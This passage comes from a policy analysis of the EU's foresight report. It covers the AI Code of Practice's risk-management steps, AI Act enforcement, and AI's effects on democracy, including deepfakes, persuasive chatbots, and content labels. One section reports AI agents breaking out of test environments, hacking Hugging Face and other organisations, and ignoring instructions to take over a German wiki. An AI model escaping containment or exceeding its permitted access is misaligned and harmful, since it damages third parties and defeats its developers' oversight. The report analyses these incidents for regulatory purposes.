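2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or critical infrastructure. For each risk it works out scenarios, which the Commission did not do for AI in its foresight report.
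3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Methods include uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests have underestimated the model. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if they are.
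5. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the second step. It might filter the training data, monitor what users ask for, or limit access to people it has vetted. It must also protect the model against theft, at least by a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. It contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report every six months.
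7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
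| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The AI Office checks the paperwork and can ask for more samples. Independent evaluators also test the model, unless the developer justifies doing without them. But the developer sets its own risk tiers and decides whether to release the model. Samwald and colleagues do not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, and a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. If a developer sets its tiers too high, the regulator may find out only once the model is in use.

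Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices".

### Whether the Code is a "de facto standard"

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

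Who signed matters more than how many did, because few of the signatories build models advanced enough for the chapter to apply. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Most of the leading American developers have signed, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. "De facto standard" is therefore a fair description for most of the American industry and for Mistral, but not for the world.

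The companies also had reasons to sign besides agreeing with the contents. Bertuzzi writes that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

When the foresight report came out, the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring these duties. They had applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's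 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

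### The agents that hacked other organisations

The AI Office soon had a difficult case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Another incident came to light in September. Thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The site was DSEwiki, which programmers use and anyone can edit. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages on it.

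These incidents support the Commission's concern about misalignment, or at least about models doing serious things that nobody asked for. Ordinary security failures also contributed, since a well-built testing environment should have contained the models. The incidents have no bearing on bioweapons, and they are weaker evidence for the force-multiplier claim than for misalignment, because the agents belonged to two companies with plenty of experts and no outsider gained a capability from them. However, they show that models can break into other organisations' systems largely by themselves, which is worrying if equally capable models become available to everyone.

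In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The office did so after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

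The AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face and Claude incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers have disputed the Act's reach for this reason. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The Code is clearer, committing its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to managing risks during development as well as after release. But the Code is voluntary, and the fines come from the Act. If the lawyers are right, a company could break its commitments during testing and the Commission could do little about it.

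### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI's results in cryptography come closer to what the Commission meant by a force multiplier. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

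That is expert work at a price many criminal groups could afford. But the researcher had the support of a leading AI company and access to one of its strongest models, so the result doesn't show that amateurs could do the same. The discovery also helped defenders, since nobody was using HAWK yet and its designers withdrew it the next day. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their recent cryptographic findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They evidently think such capabilities could spread.

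### The Commission's change of tone

"Resilience 2.0" left AI out of its recommendations on security. Fourteen months later, in November 2026, the Commission listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" on the first page of its work programme for 2027, alongside Russian attacks on EU soil, surging energy prices, drought and wildfires.

The remark shows that the Commission now regards such agents as a real threat, but it is not independent evidence of what went wrong. "Rogue" suggests that the models acted against their developers' wishes. The AI Office was still investigating whether the developers had taken enough care, which will decide whether they are liable. The Commission's plans for technology do not propose a specific remedy. The closest is a promise to strengthen Europe's "collective cyber preparedness", which does not mention AI agents.

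## How the report treats AI's effect on democracy

The European Commission makes four claims about AI and democracy, all on one page of the foresight report. Three have no source, and the footnote for the fourth supports only part of it.

| Claim | Support in the report |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms shrink the shared space for debate and drive polarisation | A survey figure on where young people get their news |
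| Deepfakes and AI-generated fake news can already weaken governments and influence elections | A pointer to Box 4, which is about neural data, and a general mention of recent elections |
| A few "tech billionaires" increasingly influence politics | None |
| AI could make democratic processes more efficient, transparent and inclusive | None |

### Algorithms and shared debate

Platforms such as TikTok use recommendation algorithms to choose what each user sees next, largely by predicting what will hold that person's attention. The Commission worries that people with different feeds no longer argue from the same facts. It also says the algorithms favour divisive content.

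The survey figure comes from the European Parliament's 2024 youth survey, in which 42% of young Europeans relied primarily on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube for news. It shows where they get their news, but not whether that has changed their politics. The report also says that 59% of people aged 15 to 24 tend to trust the EU, compared with 52% of all Europeans. This doesn't suggest that social media has turned young people against the EU, though trust in the EU isn't a measure of polarisation. The report adds that a political gap seems to be emerging between young women and men, for which it cites a paper on their carbon footprints.

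Experiments on the algorithms have had mixed results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. It found no significant effect on polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment that reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days in 2024. Users who were shown fewer hostile political posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The order of posts can evidently matter, but the Commission treats the effect of algorithms on polarisation as settled when researchers still disagree about it.

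### Deepfakes in real elections

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something a person never did or said. The European Commission writes that campaigns using deepfakes or AI-generated fake news are "already capable of weakening governments", destabilising markets and influencing elections. It says foreign interference and disinformation on social media in recent elections "illustrate this", but does not name a country.

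Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after the release of intelligence on Russian campaigns, particularly on TikTok, according to TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026). This supports the Commission's concern about foreign interference, but it isn't evidence about deepfakes, because a network of fake accounts can also promote genuine videos of a candidate.

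Moldova's parliamentary election is a better example of AI use in an election, though it took place after the foresight report came out. The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) describes "widespread use of AI generated content" in that campaign, alongside cyberattacks, fake bomb alerts, fake news sites and vote-buying. Because so many methods were used at once, nobody can say how many votes the AI content changed. The Commission treats Moldova as proof that a country can resist manipulation.

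Studies of the 2024 elections found less AI deception than many people had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from around the world collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that people who did mean to deceive could have produced similar material cheaply without AI. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections that year.

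Counting viral items misses private messages and undetected fakes, and AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024. In *European Democracy Shield*, a briefing for Parliament, Bressanelli (2025) lists the misuse of generative AI among the major threats to democracy and notes that risks peak before elections. A convincing fake released the night before a vote could do damage before anyone had time to expose it. The phrase "capable of influencing elections" is therefore a fair warning, but the Commission overstates the case when it says that recent elections illustrate it.

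### Chatbots that argue

The Commission says almost nothing about the separate risk of chatbots changing people's minds in conversation. The best evidence on this appeared in December 2025, three months after the foresight report.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each voter talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

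In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

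Both experiments measured survey answers rather than votes. The researchers also paid participants to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to discuss politics with its chatbot. That may be getting easier, since the European Commission observes in the Shield that people increasingly use generative AI for information, including about politics. On this evidence, the foresight report understates the risk from chatbots. A company that quietly trained a popular assistant to favour one party could reach far more voters than any single fake video, and fact-checkers would not see the conversations.

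### Box 4 and neural data

The Commission sends readers who want to know more about deepfakes to Box 4, titled "a penny for your thoughts". It doesn't mention deepfakes. It is about neural data, meaning data that the nervous system generates, which a wearable device might record. The European Commission reasons roughly as follows:

1. Wearable devices collect signals from people's nervous systems, and technology companies increasingly want this data.
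2. Large language models can already take emotions into account. With neural data they could respond to a person's emotional needs much better.
3. Algorithms can now predict which content will "superspread" on social media.
4. Someone who combined these abilities could steer political behaviour, both of individuals and of whole societies.

If a headband detected that its wearer became tense when reading about crime, an AI assistant connected to it could choose crime as its subject and adjust its tone until the signal changed. The system would no longer need to infer from clicks how a message had affected someone.

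The argument is weak where it moves from reading emotions to changing votes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little to persuasion, although they used ordinary information about participants, not neural data. It is also not possible to tell from a signal of stress what caused it. The Commission presents the idea only as a possibility, and horizon scanning is meant to identify possibilities.

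The report suggests that privacy rights may need to cover neural data, but none of its eight areas of action addresses this. The AI Act already bans some manipulative AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but it's unclear whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

### Technology companies and billionaires

The European Commission says that members of a "new global oligarchy" increasingly influence politics. In its paragraph on AI, it adds that a few dominant companies shape research agendas and policy, which blurs the line between commercial and public actors. It does not name any of these people or companies, or cite sources for these claims.

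The report could easily have cited evidence. Elon Musk, who owns X, spent more than $250 million in support of Trump's 2024 campaign and endorsed the far-right AfD before Germany's election in February 2025. Both were attempts to influence politics, though it is harder to establish how many votes they changed.

The Commission uses the word "oligarchy" but proposes nothing specific about it in area 7, the report's chapter on democracy. In the Shield, it plans to work with member states on anonymous donations and cryptocurrency in political funding. In the three months before a vote, EU law also bans political advertising paid for from outside the EU. Neither measure would stop a platform's owner from openly promoting a party on it.

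### What AI could do for democracy

The fourth claim is the only hopeful one. The Commission gives it half a sentence, but there is some evidence for it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) had small groups in Britain write down their views on divisive questions. A language model drafted a joint statement, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is modest, and a statement that people like may still be a poor basis for policy. But a model can mediate in hundreds of groups at once, which could make citizens' assemblies cheaper and open them to more people.

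The European Economic and Social Committee points out that the Commission examines threats to democracy but not the resilience of the EU's own institutions. The Committee wants a foresight exercise on the future of the EU's public administration, including a stress test of its capacity to absorb AI in regulatory and executive work. The exercise would also examine whether the administration could manage a larger Union, since the EU may enlarge by 2030.

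This seems one of the Committee's most useful suggestions, because the test would be easy to design. The Commission could imagine a public consultation that draws two million replies, most of them written by AI. Officials would need AI to summarise them, and someone would have to check that the summary included any unusual but important objection. In the foresight report, the Commission asks for a "resilient, modern, and efficient public administration" but does not consider such a case.

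### Area 7 and the European Democracy Shield

In area 7, the European Commission asks the EU to counter disinformation "amplified by social media and AI algorithms" and says that the Commission should propose measures on democratic resilience. Ursula von der Leyen had already promised such measures, under the name "Democracy Shield", before the 2024 European elections, according to Quaritsch (2025). The Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief presented the Democracy Shield on 12 November 2025, two months after the foresight report.

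| Recommendation in area 7 | Nearest measure in the Shield |
|---|---|
| Media and digital literacy, especially in schools | New guidelines for teachers that cover generative AI; support for national action plans |
| Trusted and independent sources of information | A programme to fund independent journalism; a European network of fact-checkers |
| Protection of young people from social media's effects, especially on mental health | A review of audiovisual rules, including for influencers' content |
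| Stronger tools against foreign manipulation | A European Centre for Democratic Resilience; a crisis protocol for online platforms |
| Deliberative democracy | A citizens' panel on democratic resilience; a hub for digital tools that help people take part in politics |

The Shield repeats the foresight report's sentence about algorithms and shared debate almost word for word, again without evidence. But it connects the claim to the Digital Services Act of 2022, which the foresight report leaves out. The act requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and it lets the European Commission examine how their algorithms work. It therefore addresses divisive feeds more directly than media literacy lessons, which leave the feeds unchanged.

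In the Shield, the Commission also goes further on AI in elections, promising guidance on its use, voluntary commitments by political parties, and support for tools that detect deepfakes of politicians.

The foresight report asks for "evidence-informed" action on young people. Its evidence that social media harms them is Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024), whose causal claims other psychologists dispute.

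The main objection to the Shield is that it is mostly voluntary. TEPSA, a network of European political researchers, says the Shield lacks "legislative bite" and focuses too much on disinformation. Fact-checking cannot repair the harm a government does by weakening its own courts or press. Quaritsch argues that protecting democracy requires consistent commitment from the EU and national governments, not just more strategies.

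In June 2026 the European Parliament's special committee went further and called for binding tools, stronger sanctions, and a legal mandate and budget for the new centre, according to Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). The full Parliament adopted the recommendations on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026).

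All 27 member states have joined the centre. It began piloting its platform for outside experts on 29 September, according to EDMO's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience launches the pilot phase* (2026). In October it extended its work to candidate countries, including Moldova and Ukraine. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up democratic resilience drive, extending it to candidate nations* (2026) lists crisis exercises and common methods for detecting foreign manipulation among the joint projects.

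### Labels on AI-generated content

The EU's most specific legal response to deepfakes is the AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They bind both the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*).

Providers must mark their AI systems' output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it, and a similar duty covers some AI-generated text on public matters. Chatbots must also make clear that they are AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026).

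Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives a maximum fine equal to the one for developers of general-purpose models. Also on 2 December, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This could help women in politics, whom the Commission describes in the Shield as particular targets of attacks.

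Text is the hardest kind of content to mark as AI-generated, because copied text carries no hidden file data. One method steers the model's choice of words into a pattern that software can recognise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts have rejected claims that such watermarks make the writing worse.

Labels will help most with content from people who follow the law. A foreign intelligence service won't label its fakes and can run a downloadable model without the marking. Labels may also do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Telling participants that AI had written the arguments did not significantly affect how much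 they changed their minds.
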